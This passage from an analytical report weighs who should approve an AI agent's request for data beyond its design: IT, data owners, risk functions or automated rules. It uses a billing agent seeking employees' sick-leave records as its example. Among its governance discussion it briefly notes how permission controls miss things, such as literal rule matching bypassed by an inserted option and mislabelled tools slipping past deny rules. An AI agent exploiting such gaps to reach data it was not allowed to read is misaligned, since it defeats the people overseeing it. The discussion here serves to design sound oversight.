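This answers the objection about knowledge and weakens the one about speed, but it gives up most of the original claim and leaves IT mainly with a power to refuse. IT should be able to block a request that HR has approved if it cannot verify the agent, if the agent shows signs of compromise, or if HR agreed to release two columns but the HR system can release only the whole file. It should also be able to cut off access in an emergency without consulting HR, since interrupting an analysis of complaints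 does far less harm than leaking medical records. Granting access would then require HR to agree that the use is proper and IT to confirm that it can keep the agent within the limits HR set.

IT would still have some discretion in how it enforces a rule. Suppose HR allows managers to see staffing levels but not individual absences, and an engineer has to turn that into a database query. In a team of two, a manager who sees a headcount of one knows who is away, so the engineer has to set a minimum team size or go back to HR. Engineers probably make many such choices without thinking of them as policy. HR could catch some mistakes by checking sample output before the rule takes effect.

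HR may also take days to answer a request that IT might have answered in minutes. Some datasets have no active owner and no written requirements, so the outcome depends on the default IT has configured. Refusing by default is an inconvenience, but if the default gives access to any authenticated agent, IT has in effect approved the request without looking at it.

### The billing-support agent under IT approval

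An IT team that held the original view would first check that the agent's identity is valid, its software is in order and a support manager really did set the task. If so, the team might let it read the support department's absence records for one hour. The manager's lack of access to the file would no longer prevent this, because the agent now has its own identity and permissions. The grant would be exemplary by the technical standards in Microsoft's guidance, since it is narrow, temporary and easy to trace, but it would also let a billing manager find out about other people's illnesses. A more cautious team might refuse because the file is labelled "restricted", but then the outcome depends on whoever chose the label, and HR was better placed than IT to choose it.

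If IT only enforces access decisions, the gateway blocks the request and IT refers it to the head of HR, with the manager's name and the reason for the task. IT can add facts HR may not know, such as whether the system can produce daily headcounts without names. If HR agrees to release the headcounts, IT gives the agent access to them until the task is finished. If HR does not reply, the agent gets no access to the file and has to tell the manager that it could not test its staffing explanation.

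## The case for approval by data owners

An identity team can work out which agent is requesting a file of employee absences, but it has to ask HR what the file is for. People who favour approval by data owners conclude that HR should decide whether to grant access. The head of HR knows why the company began recording reasons for absence, what it told employees about who would read them, and how a manager might misuse them. The agent and the IT department can learn this only from written records, which often don't exist.

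A data owner's knowledge matters most when an agent needs access to data outside its original design. Existing permissions reflect the uses the company foresaw, so they are a poor guide to new ones. Somebody has to judge whether a new use fits the terms on which the company obtained the data. For example, a supplier may have revealed its costs on the understanding that only the purchasing team would see them. The head of purchasing will remember that understanding even if the database labels the file only "contracts".

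An owner can also suggest something better than what the agent requested. For example, HR may already produce a weekly staffing report without names that could answer the support manager's question, but that neither the agent nor IT knows about.

### The owner's role in security standards

Security standards give data owners much of this authority, though less firmly than advocates sometimes suggest. NIST's glossary entry *information owner* defines the owner as an official with "statutory or operational authority for specified information" who is responsible for the controls on its collection, processing, dissemination and disposal. Open Measure's *Information Owner (Dictionary Entry)* reproduces a fuller list of duties from a 2006 NIST handbook, under which the owner sets the rules for appropriate use of the information and decides who can access the system that holds it and with what privileges.

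The main international standard for managing information security, ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO/IEC, 2022), is vaguer. It requires every organisation to keep an inventory of its information and related assets, "including owners". Its control on access rights requires the organisation to grant, review, change and remove access according to its own policy, but does not name an approver. A company could therefore list the head of HR as an owner in its inventory, let the IT service desk approve every request, and still comply. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, comes closer to supporting approval by owners. According to a compliance vendor's summary, ISMS.online's *Ensuring Secure Access*, the asset's owner authorises access, and the organisation can assign approval and implementation to different people.

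### Purpose limitation, applied to the absence records

For personal data, the owner's questions are also legal ones. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, a rule known as purpose limitation. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) point out that the rule allows some new uses. Unless the person consents or a law specifically allows the new use, the organisation must assess whether it is compatible with the original purpose, and Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider. Britain's own version of the law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now sets out a separate test in Article 8A with nearly the same five factors.

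One factor is the link between the old purpose and the new one. Sick leave and billing complaints are only loosely linked, through staffing. The link would be closer if HR had told employees that it also used absence data to plan staffing levels, and the head of HR is most likely to know whether HR told them this.

The context in which the data was collected matters too. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, interprets that context as the relationship of trust between the parties and what people could reasonably expect. Employees have little choice about reporting an illness to their employer. They probably expect their manager to know that they are away, but would be surprised if another department's software had read the reason.

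Some entries name medical conditions, and health data gets heightened protection, which is a strong reason not to give the agent access. Removing the column of reasons would help a good deal, although someone can still sometimes infer an illness from the dates alone.

Helbing's guide describes the test as stricter when the possible consequences for people are more serious. Here a manager might decide that an employee who was ill for six weeks is unreliable, or the agent's report might in effect blame the complaints on that employee. Either could plausibly happen, because the agent is looking for absences that explain poor service.

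Safeguards can count in favour of a new use, and the law gives encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as examples. Neither helps much in this case, because an authorised agent can still read an encrypted file, and colleagues in a team of six can easily tell which code belongs to the person who was away in March. Daily headcounts for larger teams would be a much better safeguard.

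The law provides no formula for weighing these factors, but releasing the whole file would probably fail the test, while releasing headcounts would probably pass. The headcounts may not even need that test because, according to Dastra, a vendor of privacy software, the GDPR does not treat further processing for statistical purposes as incompatible with the original purpose. That exception has conditions and would not cover a manager who used the figures to make decisions about particular employees. Health data also needs its own legal justification under Article 9, even if the new purpose is compatible.

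These arguments support consulting the head of HR, but they don't give the head of HR the final say in law. The law places the duty on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If the head of HR approves an incompatible use, the company has broken the law and can't use the approval as a defence. The company may also need an impact assessment or advice from its data protection officer first. The case for approval by data owners therefore depends on their knowledge, and is weaker where that knowledge is lacking.

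### Research committees that approve unplanned uses

Genetic research already has a process for approving unplanned uses of data. People give samples and consent to certain kinds of research, and years later other scientists want the data for questions nobody anticipated. A *data access committee* decides whether they may have it. According to *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022), these committees check that the proposed use is permitted, that the requester is qualified, and that the project has its regulatory and ethical approvals. With small changes, the same checks would suit an agent's request for data.

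Some of these systems require approval for the purpose as well as the person. *The European Health Data Space in communicable diseases surveillance* describes a European pilot in which a Finnish team already had the datasets it needed from earlier work on COVID-19, but still had to get a new authorisation to reuse them. In a company with that rule, an HR analyst's permission to open sick-leave records would not be enough to let the analyst's agent use them to explain complaints.

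Committee members believe that their knowledge of the data is essential. Those interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* unanimously rejected fully automated decisions. Some doubted that software could judge sensitive reuse without understanding the ethical, legal and social context in which people had provided the data. They have an obvious interest in thinking so, but the compatibility test does depend on that kind of context.

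Data access committees are an imperfect precedent for approval by an internal data owner. In *From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices of data access committees*, Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015) note that these committees are usually independent bodies rather than the individual researchers who hold the data. The head of HR, by contrast, decides alone and runs the department that collected the records.

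The committees also struggled when software made the request. *The Challenges and Lessons Learned Building a New UK Infrastructure* (Jefferson, Milligan and colleagues, 2024) describes CO-CONNECT, a project that worked with 22 British organisations that held COVID-19 data. Approved researchers could ask, for example, how many people under 40 had tested positive. Software inside each organisation ran the query and returned only a total, so no outsider saw a patient's record.

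The arrangement was fairly safe and the organisations supported it, but approval took a long time. Their forms assumed that a person would read the data. Some national bodies required four forms, each more than 100 pages long, for four different committees or approvers. The data access committees did not seem content to rely on the security teams' assessment of the software. They asked for more technical detail, which in some cases they apparently lacked the expertise to judge. Jefferson and colleagues write that the national bodies were "unsure of how to say 'yes'".

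An HR department could easily respond to an AI agent in the same way. HR could judge the use while IT vouches for the limits on the agent, but this works only if HR is willing to accept IT's word.

### Turnaround times and consistency

The best figures on committees' speed come from *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 35 committee members around the world. Of those who answered the question, 36% said their committee usually finished a review in less than a week, and 27% said it took about a month or longer. These are members' own estimates from a small sample. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* gives a median of 28 days and a mean of 40 for decisions on its studies, so a minority of requests must take much longer than a month. In British Columbia, *Population Data BC* reports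 that it takes four to six months on average to get the data after submitting a request.

An agent in the middle of a task can't wait for any of these committees, but a company could avoid much of what delays them. In the 2024 survey, 71% of members blamed incomplete applications, 34% blamed verifying the researcher's identity and 23% blamed checks on the researcher's institution. Inside a company, IT has already identified the agent and its user, and software can at least fill in every box on a form. An owner asked one short question by a known colleague should be able to answer within hours, although these studies do not measure how quickly company managers reply.

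Disagreement is harder to remove. In the same survey, 29% of members cited different readings of the terms for sharing data as a common cause of delay. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a consent form that prohibits "commercial use". Some committees took this to exclude companies altogether, and others to exclude commercial purposes, whoever was pursuing them. Interpretations also shifted over time. A company with a single owner for each dataset would avoid arguments within a committee, but the next head of HR might still read the same terms differently.

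Committees don't always check what the original consent form promised. When asked how often their committee consults the form, 25% of members answered "rarely" and 12% answered "never". Some may work from a reliable summary. But about a third of the members served on committees that managed more than 500 datasets, too many for anyone to remember the terms of each. An owner's special knowledge therefore depends partly on good records, which other people could also read.

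### Missing owners, derived data and the cost of refusing

Many datasets have an owner only on paper. The manager who commissioned a file may have changed jobs, and the inventory may still list a department that no longer exists. Even in health research, where the role is well established, 71% of surveyed committee members said the role was not part of their job description. *Attitudes towards data access and sharing health data for research* (Varhol, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 people who manage health data and handle requests to use it at nine Australian organisations. Most reported no formal training for the role. One recalled that in a previous job at Britain's National Health Service it "wasn't really a role", but something the IT department added to somebody's existing work.

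Ownership becomes less clear when people combine data. The CO-CONNECT project team wanted to reuse a collection of linked Scottish health records that closely matched its needs. The team learned that it could not request a copy because the collection was not a "real" dataset, only extracts from many sources. It therefore could not benefit from the months others had spent linking and cleaning the records.

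Agents constantly produce derived data. If the billing-support agent writes a table that matches complaints to staff shortages, the support manager could claim ownership because it concerns billing, and the head of HR could do so because it contains absence data. A cautious default is to apply the strictest conditions of any source until an owner relaxes them. That protects employees, but as the agent merges more sources, more of its working files would come under HR's rules.

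Owners also have a reason to refuse good requests. If the absence file leaks, the head of HR has to explain it to the employees and perhaps to the regulator. If HR refuses, the support manager's question goes unanswered and customers wait longer, but this doesn't affect HR's results. Varhol and colleagues heard about fear for the organisation's reputation, and one participant described territorial attitudes to data. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* (van der Meer, Hesam and colleagues, 2026), a study of Dutch research data, observes that data holders want to spend as little time as possible on access requests.

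This bias is the opposite of the IT department's, and it is safer for medical records. Owners also seem able to move faster when delay has consequences for them. Varhol and colleagues found that government organisations had a faster track for requests from ministers, although those requests still had to go through ethical and governance checks.

### When one task needs five owners

Suppose the agent investigates the staffing explanation further. The analysis needs five datasets, each with a different owner: absence records from HR, shift rotas from the planning team, call logs from the telephone team, contractors' timesheets from purchasing and the training department's calendar.

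If each of *n* owners independently approves a sound request with probability *p*, all of them approve it with probability *p*ⁿ. If five owners each approve 90% of sound requests, the probability that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The company loses roughly four sound requests in ten, even though no owner is unreasonable. For all five to approve 90% of sound requests, each would have to approve about 98%.

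Real owners don't decide independently, so 59% is only illustrative. If all five object to the same requests, the joint approval rate stays at 90%. If their objections never overlap, it falls to 50%.

Requiring several approvals is attractive because the same arithmetic applies to bad requests. If each owner wrongly approved 30% of bad requests, all five would approve only about 0.2% of them. But this assumes that every owner examines the whole request, and in practice each is likely to consider only their own dataset. For example, HR might release headcounts without names, and the planning team might release the rota. Neither would have a reason to refuse, but the agent could combine the two datasets to work out who was ill. Requiring five approvals can therefore block many good requests and still miss the bad ones that most need a second look.

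Waiting adds to the problem, because the slowest owner determines when the task can finish. *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* (Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues, 2025) describes a research team's requests to eight New Zealand agencies for data on 859 people, all of whom had consented. Seven agencies approved, and the eighth, the social development ministry, declined because it lacked the capacity to do the work. Approval took between 34 and 452 days, with a mean of 193, and the team needed two years and four months to finish collecting the data. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting, since by the team's own estimate the emails, calls, meetings and forms took its members only about 25 hours, not counting legal review and weekly team meetings.

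Seven of the eight agencies approved, which is close to the 90% in the calculation, though eight agencies are too few to establish a rate. The result suggests that owners obstruct good requests more through delay and lack of staff than by objecting to the use. This is encouraging because a company can fix delay more easily than it can change an owner's judgement.

### Deputies, pre-approved uses and deadlines

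The simplest remedy is to give each owner a deputy. At several of CO-CONNECT's partners, only one person could sign an application, and at one of these the backlog meant a six-month wait. If each of the five owners is available on 80% of working days and their absences are unrelated, all five are available on only 33% of days. If each has an equally available deputy, either the owner or the deputy is available for all five on about 82% of days. The deputy has to share the owner's knowledge, so a sensible choice for the absence file would be someone who administers sick leave, not an IT manager.

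Owners can also approve a class of uses before anyone requests them. Genetic researchers have done this with the Data Use Ontology, a shared vocabulary that had 25 terms when Lawson, Cabili and colleagues described it in 2021. Some terms name a permitted use, such as research on a specific disease, and others add a restriction. The terms form a hierarchy, so a dataset that allows any health research automatically allows research on melanoma. According to *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021), the vocabulary could express 118 of the 123 sets of restrictions in a test, or 96%. In a comparison that Rahimzadeh and colleagues cite, software that matched requests to these terms reached the same decision as the human committee in all 51 cases. This shows that, at least for those requests, committees were applying rules that someone could write down, though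 it does not show that their decisions were right.

If the head of HR opened daily headcounts to agents in this way, the rule would need limits, such as covering only teams of ten or more, covering only the past year, and banning agents from combining the counts with rotas. The billing-support agent would then get its figures in seconds, but a request for names or reasons would still go to HR. The rota clause would be the hardest to write, because the data owner has to anticipate what else the agent will be able to read.

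The requests that remain need a deadline. DPUK treats a project as closed if a study's committee has not responded within 200 days, so an owner can refuse by doing nothing. Treating silence as approval would be worse, since an agent could then get the medical records by asking during a holiday. A company could instead pass an unanswered request to the deputy after a few hours, and the next day to an executive responsible for both HR and customer support. That executive would have to answer for both a leak and the unexplained complaints, which corrects some of the owner's bias towards refusal.

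Finland went further in 2019, when it created a single permit authority for health and social data so that researchers no longer had to apply to every hospital and registry separately. Van der Meer and colleagues report that waits for data from several sources, which had been as long as fourteen months, fell to an average of a few months. A company that did the same would avoid the five-owner problem, but its central approver wouldn't know what HR had promised employees unless HR had written it down.

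## The case for approval by risk and compliance functions

People who favour approval by a risk or compliance function want the decision to go to staff who neither run the agent nor depend on its results. The support manager wants the complaints explained, the IT service desk wants to close the request, and the head of HR would be held responsible for a leak, so all three have a reason to prefer one answer before they have read the request.

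Supporters of approval by risk and compliance functions also argue that only a central function can see exposure build up. Most approvers look at one request at a time, and each request may carry very little risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose each grant has a 0.5% chance of leading to a serious leak, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak from *n* grants is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches about 63% at 200 grants, even though every approver was right to call their own grant low-risk. In practice, leaks often share a cause, such as one compromised tool that many agents use, so a company might have fewer but worse incidents than in this example.

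As an agent gains access to more data sources, the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of grants. Three sources form three pairs and twelve form 66, since *n* sources form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Twelve owners may each have examined their own dataset without anyone being responsible for the pairs. IT's identity team may well have a list of every grant, so the risk function would judge the risk of the combined access and set a limit on it.

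### Where each approver stands in the three lines model

Companies commonly describe these roles with the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. First line roles deliver products and services and manage the risks of doing so. Second line roles advise on those risks, monitor them and challenge how the first line manages them. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and answers to the board. All three lines work at the same time.

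The support manager is in the first line. The head of HR is too, according to the IIA, which puts support functions there but notes that some people count HR as second line. On that reading, a data owner who controls access to the absence file is doing part of the ordinary work of running the business. In IT, the service desk that opens accounts does first-line work, while security specialists who monitor and challenge other teams do second-line work.

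The risk function is by definition part of the second line. Written rules and model reviewers are controls and don't belong to any line, so what matters is who sets them and is accountable for them. If the agent's developers write the rules, the first line is in effect approving its own requests.

Internal audit should not approve any access, because it stays independent by keeping out of management's decisions and does not give assurance on work it was recently responsible for. The board does have a role, because it decides how much risk the organisation will accept. It could reasonably ban agents from reading employees' medical details, for example.

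How separate the second line must be from the first depends on the company. *Explained*, from the Chartered IIA in Britain and Ireland, describes blending the two lines as practical for some organisations, whereas financial regulators require a clear division. In a subscription company with 60 employees, the risk function may be a finance director who has only an afternoon for the work.

Even a large, separate risk function is less neutral than its supporters suggest. The IIA describes second line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A chief risk officer who reports directly to the board is harder to pressure, but still belongs to the management team whose plans the agent is meant to advance.

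### Impact assessments and the data protection officer

For personal data, Article 35 of the GDPR specifies the form of this review. An organisation must carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, particularly where the processing uses new technology. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people whose data is processed, and set out measures to reduce those risks. A risk function used to thinking about fines and lost customers has to focus on harm to those people when it does this assessment.

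Large-scale use of health data always requires an assessment. One support department's absence records may not count as large-scale, but using them could still require one. In guidance from 2017, the European data protection regulators listed nine warning signs and advised that any two would usually call for an assessment. The billing-support agent's request has at least four. The data is sensitive, it concerns employees (who can't easily refuse their employer), the agent would combine it with data collected for other purposes, and the technology is new.

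An assessment can take weeks, which is too long for an agent in the middle of a task. But Article 35 allows one assessment to cover a set of similar operations with similar risks, so the company could assess once whether agents may use absence data for staffing questions, and reassess when the risk changes. If the assessment shows that the risk would stay high despite safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before starting. The regulator has up to eight weeks to reply and can take six more, so most companies would sensibly drop a question about billing complaints at that point.

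The company itself has to carry out the assessment, with advice from its *data protection officer* if it has one. The company may not instruct the officer on how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it, and the officer reports to the highest level of management. However, the officer's role is to advise and monitor, and the GDPR gives them no right to approve or forbid a use of data.

Article 38(6) makes it difficult for a company to add that right, because it allows the officer to have other duties only if they create no conflict of interests. The regulators' 2017 guidance on these officers lists the head of HR and the head of IT among the posts that may conflict, which counts against two of the candidates in the running example also serving as the officer. In the *X-FAB Dresden* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict may exist where the officer's other tasks involve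 determining the objectives and methods of processing. Someone who decides each day which agents may use absence records, and for what purpose, is arguably determining both.

A data protection officer who also holds a senior risk job can breach the GDPR's rule against conflicts of interest. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. If the risk function approves agents' requests for data, its head should probably not be the person who advises on whether those approvals are lawful.

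### What bank supervisors in the United States expect

Banks have long kept risk staff separate from the business, so bank supervisors might be expected to have addressed who should approve an agent's access. From 2011, American banks used SR 11-7, guidance on the risk of relying on statistical models. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get things changed, and for control staff to have the authority to restrict how a bank used a model. Many of its principles would apply easily to an agent.

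In April the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the earlier guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps effective challenge. Two of its other points are closely relevant to an agent's access to data outside its original design. The agencies suggest more analysis of the new use and a review of existing controls before a bank extends a model beyond its original application. They also recommend assessing risk in aggregate, including where several models depend on the same data.

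But a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose controls for them under their own governance practices. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also doesn't assign approval to a central function. The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. Supporters of a central approver for agents can use the guidance's reasoning about aggregate risk, but can't cite it as a rule.

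Supervisors have since started to fill the gap. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of agents (Law360, *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*). The agencies also plan to ask banks how they use agents (Quartz, 2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

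In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the most detailed document so far, a framework for its examiners called *Super Intelligence*. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

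*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the parts of the framework most relevant to access approval. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document which data and systems an agent is allowed to access. It may reconsider privacy when the data or the purpose changes, and its governance may include "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates". A billing agent's move into HR records looks like a material change. However, the summary does not specify who should hold the approval authority, and the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

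The framework offers little support for the argument that risk functions should approve access because risk accumulates across agents. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and says banks are not required to aggregate the risk from it, though a bank may still add up what its agents can reach.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and updated it in May with feedback and case studies from companies (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The framework is guidance for organisations in any industry. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and "explicit escalation paths" when an agent needs more than its usual permissions. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent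 more access than they have themselves. Under this rule, the support manager could not authorise the agent to read the absence file.

IMDA lets each organisation decide who receives escalations. In its illustration of how to divide responsibilities, senior leaders set the limits on an agent's access to data, cybersecurity teams define the basic safeguards, and there is no separate risk function. A case study from PwC Singapore does include a technology risk team, which has an ordinary second line role. It advises on access rights and data sources for a report-writing agent but does not approve them, and the agent's business owner remains accountable for its use.

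In October the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk for financial firms, which cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the guidelines, boards and senior management should oversee AI risk, with clear accountabilities (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The parts on oversight and risk systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed on AI agents.

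The closest thing to rules for individual actions is currently a July white paper that financial firms developed and published with MAS, described in Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). It sets out safeguards that apply while an agent is running, so that it can carry out financial tasks safely and reliably. The paper is an industry proposal, so a bank that deploys an agent this winter still has to choose its own approver.

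### When the reviewer becomes an operator

Suppose the risk function approves 40 access requests a day, and one of those approvals leads to a leak of employees' diagnoses. The company would normally ask its risk function whether the approval process was sound, but the risk function ran that process. It would be reviewing its own work, probably with the same assumptions that led to the mistake.

According to the Chartered IIA's *New lines*, internal auditors cannot be independent of management while also taking on management's responsibilities. That rule applies only to internal audit, and the three lines model allows second line staff, such as those in risk, to take part in management decisions. A risk function can therefore approve access requests without breaking the model, but it loses much of the detachment that was the reason for choosing it as the approver.

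The managers who want the data may also become less careful if they expect someone else to catch problems, even though the IIA holds first-line managers responsible for risk, including where the law requires a separate risk function. A risk team also has much the same reason as a data owner to refuse access, because it takes the blame for leaks and gets no credit when an agent explains a rise in complaints. It also knows less than HR about the absence file and less than IT about the database.

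Defenders of the risk function reply that it should leave routine requests to others. It would set the thresholds above which a request needs more scrutiny, decide the exceptions and hold a veto. For example, HR could release headcounts for teams of ten or more without consulting anyone. Any request for data about named employees or for health details would go to the risk function, as would any request that gave one agent access to more than, say, five sensitive sources at once. The last threshold limits how much sensitive access an agent can accumulate, which no individual data owner can do.

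Dayos, a company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorts requests in roughly this way. Before letting an agent handle its internal IT tickets, it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year on software licences but gives no figure for mistakes.

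Dayos's categories also show how much the treatment of a request depends on where the thresholds lie. Dayos puts "access requests" in the automated group and "permission modifications" in the forbidden one, and a request for the absence file could be either. It justifies automating the first group by saying that every action in it can be reversed. That is true of a password reset but not of reading a file, so any request to read sensitive data should score badly on reversibility even though the agent changes nothing.

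The reply preserves some of the risk function's independence, but less than promised. Each exception is still an operating decision, and if the same exception arrives every week, the risk function is back to approving routine requests. It would do better to turn a repeated exception into a rule or a ban. A veto compromises independence less than a duty to approve, because the manager and the data owner still have to justify the use. But if the risk function sees every request and could stop any of them, people will reasonably assume it approves of those it doesn't stop. Limiting the veto to requests above the thresholds reduces this problem, and internal audit can then review both the thresholds and the exceptions.

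### Evidence from software change boards

Software teams have long argued about a similar arrangement. Many companies require a *change advisory board*, a group from outside the team, to approve changes before they reach customers. The research group DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) has asked about this in its surveys. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports the results, drawing on more than 23,000 responses collected over four years.

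Respondents said either that an outside manager or board approved every change, that outside approval applied only to high-risk changes, that their team relied on peer review, or that it had no approval process. They also reported how often the team released software, how long a change took to reach customers, how quickly the team restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed.

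External approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better, while requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with performance. DORA's 2019 report similarly found that respondents whose organisations required formal external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and it also found no evidence of fewer failures.

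These are correlations from people's own accounts of their teams. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, so the sample doesn't represent all software teams. Cause could also run the other way, since a company may set up a board because it has had bad outages. This matters most for the finding on failures, because if boards prevent some failures but companies with fragile systems are more likely to create boards, the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation.

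Software releases are also only loosely comparable to data access. A faulty release usually causes visible trouble within hours and the team can withdraw it, whereas an agent's misuse of medical records may never be discovered and can't be reversed. DORA did not measure that kind of harm. Its surveys are fair evidence that sending everything to an outside body is slow, and that companies should not assume it makes them safer. The surveys are compatible with outside review of only high-risk requests, but they don't show that such review prevents harm.

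### The absence file and the ticket archive

If the risk function decided every request, it would refuse this one because the file lists employees and their illnesses, the purpose is far removed from HR's reason for collecting the data, and no impact assessment covers it. With thresholds, the decision would be the same but would involve fewer people. Neither the support manager nor the head of HR could approve a request for named health data alone, and the risk function would block it until somebody had done an assessment and taken the data protection officer's advice.

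The risk function is more useful for reviewing the alternative, which is to give the agent daily headcounts without names. HR would probably release them, because nothing in them identifies anyone. But the agent can already read the archive of complaint tickets, which presumably records who answered each one. If a team's headcount falls by one for three weeks and one name disappears from its replies over the same period, the agent can work out who was away. HR may not know what the ticket archive contains, and the support manager has no particular reason to mention it. A reviewer with the full list of the agent's sources could notice the overlap and release the headcounts only after IT had removed employees' names from the agent's copy of the tickets.

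## The case for approval by rules and reviewing models

A data owner can approve a few uses before any agent requests them. The remaining proposal would handle every request this way. People decide in advance which agents may use which data and for what purposes, and software applies that policy to each request as it arrives.

Writing the rules in advance saves time and lets the head of HR consult the data protection officer about absence records and ask IT what the system can release. When answering a prompt between meetings, the same person will probably consider little beyond the file and the manager's name.

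The software might apply fixed rules, predict what a particular person would decide, or use an AI model to judge each proposed action against a written policy.

### Fixed rules on data class, purpose and role

A fixed rule ties the decision to a few facts about the request: what class of data it concerns, what the task is for, and the role of the person who set the task. If the head of HR had thought about agents and absence data in advance, the rules might look like this:

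| Data | Purpose | Who set the task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily headcounts, teams of ten or more | Planning staff levels | Any manager | Allow |
| Names and dates of absence | Administering sick leave | HR analyst | Allow |
| Names and dates of absence | Any other | Anyone | Ask the head of HR |
| Medical reasons | Any | Anyone | Refuse |

When an agent requests data, the gateway looks up the data's label, the purpose recorded when the task began, and the user's role. It finds every rule that matches and applies the strictest. If no rule matches, it applies a default, such as refusing or asking a person. No AI model takes part, so the same request always gets the same answer, and HR can test the rules on sample requests before any agent depends on them.

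Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already works partly this way. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a company can share one set of rules with all its developers. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a rule that denies an action blocks it in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. But the rules match text literally, and Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, misses the same command with an option between the two words. A rule that names the absence file could likewise miss a copy saved under another name.

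Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, 12 of which enforce permissions with ordinary code or by asking the user. None of the 21 has a proof that its enforcement works correctly. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which is a serious gap for policies that people write before they know what agents will request.

Purpose is the hardest of the three facts to establish. The database can store a label and the staff directory can supply a role, but the purpose is whatever the user or the agent declares. The support manager would probably describe a question about billing complaints as "planning staff levels", and a fixed rule cannot check whether that description is accurate. There are also too many combinations for anyone to consider each one. A company with 20 classes of data, 10 purposes and 8 roles has 1,600, so most requests will fall under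 a broad category or the default.

### Labelling the tools that a rule covers

Broad categories save work, but someone or something still has to sort tools into them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether an AI model could do this. Yan's prototype sits between an agent and its tools. It reads the name, description and list of inputs that each tool's supplier provides, attaches labels such as "delete", "spend" or "health data", and applies the user's rules to those labels.

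Three people labelled 120 tools as a standard for comparison. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model's complete set of action labels matched the human set exactly for 69.0% of those tools, or 90.0% if missing or extra secondary labels are ignored. Agreement on the sensitivity of the data, which matters more for access decisions, was 77.8%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so an ordinary collection would presumably be easier to label. Across all 120 tools, simple keyword matching had 43.3% exact agreement, compared with 72.5% for the model.

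Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. Using the model's labels, the rule let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Sending uncertain labels to a person lowered the 14% only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Just 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

A clearly written rule can therefore fail because of a wrong label. The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, so in Yan's prototype an HR tool that can return headcounts or diagnoses would carry the same labels whichever the query asked for. A company can avoid many of these errors by having HR check the labels on its own tools, which is manageable for a dozen tools but not for hundreds that agents discover as they work.

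### Predicting what a person would decide

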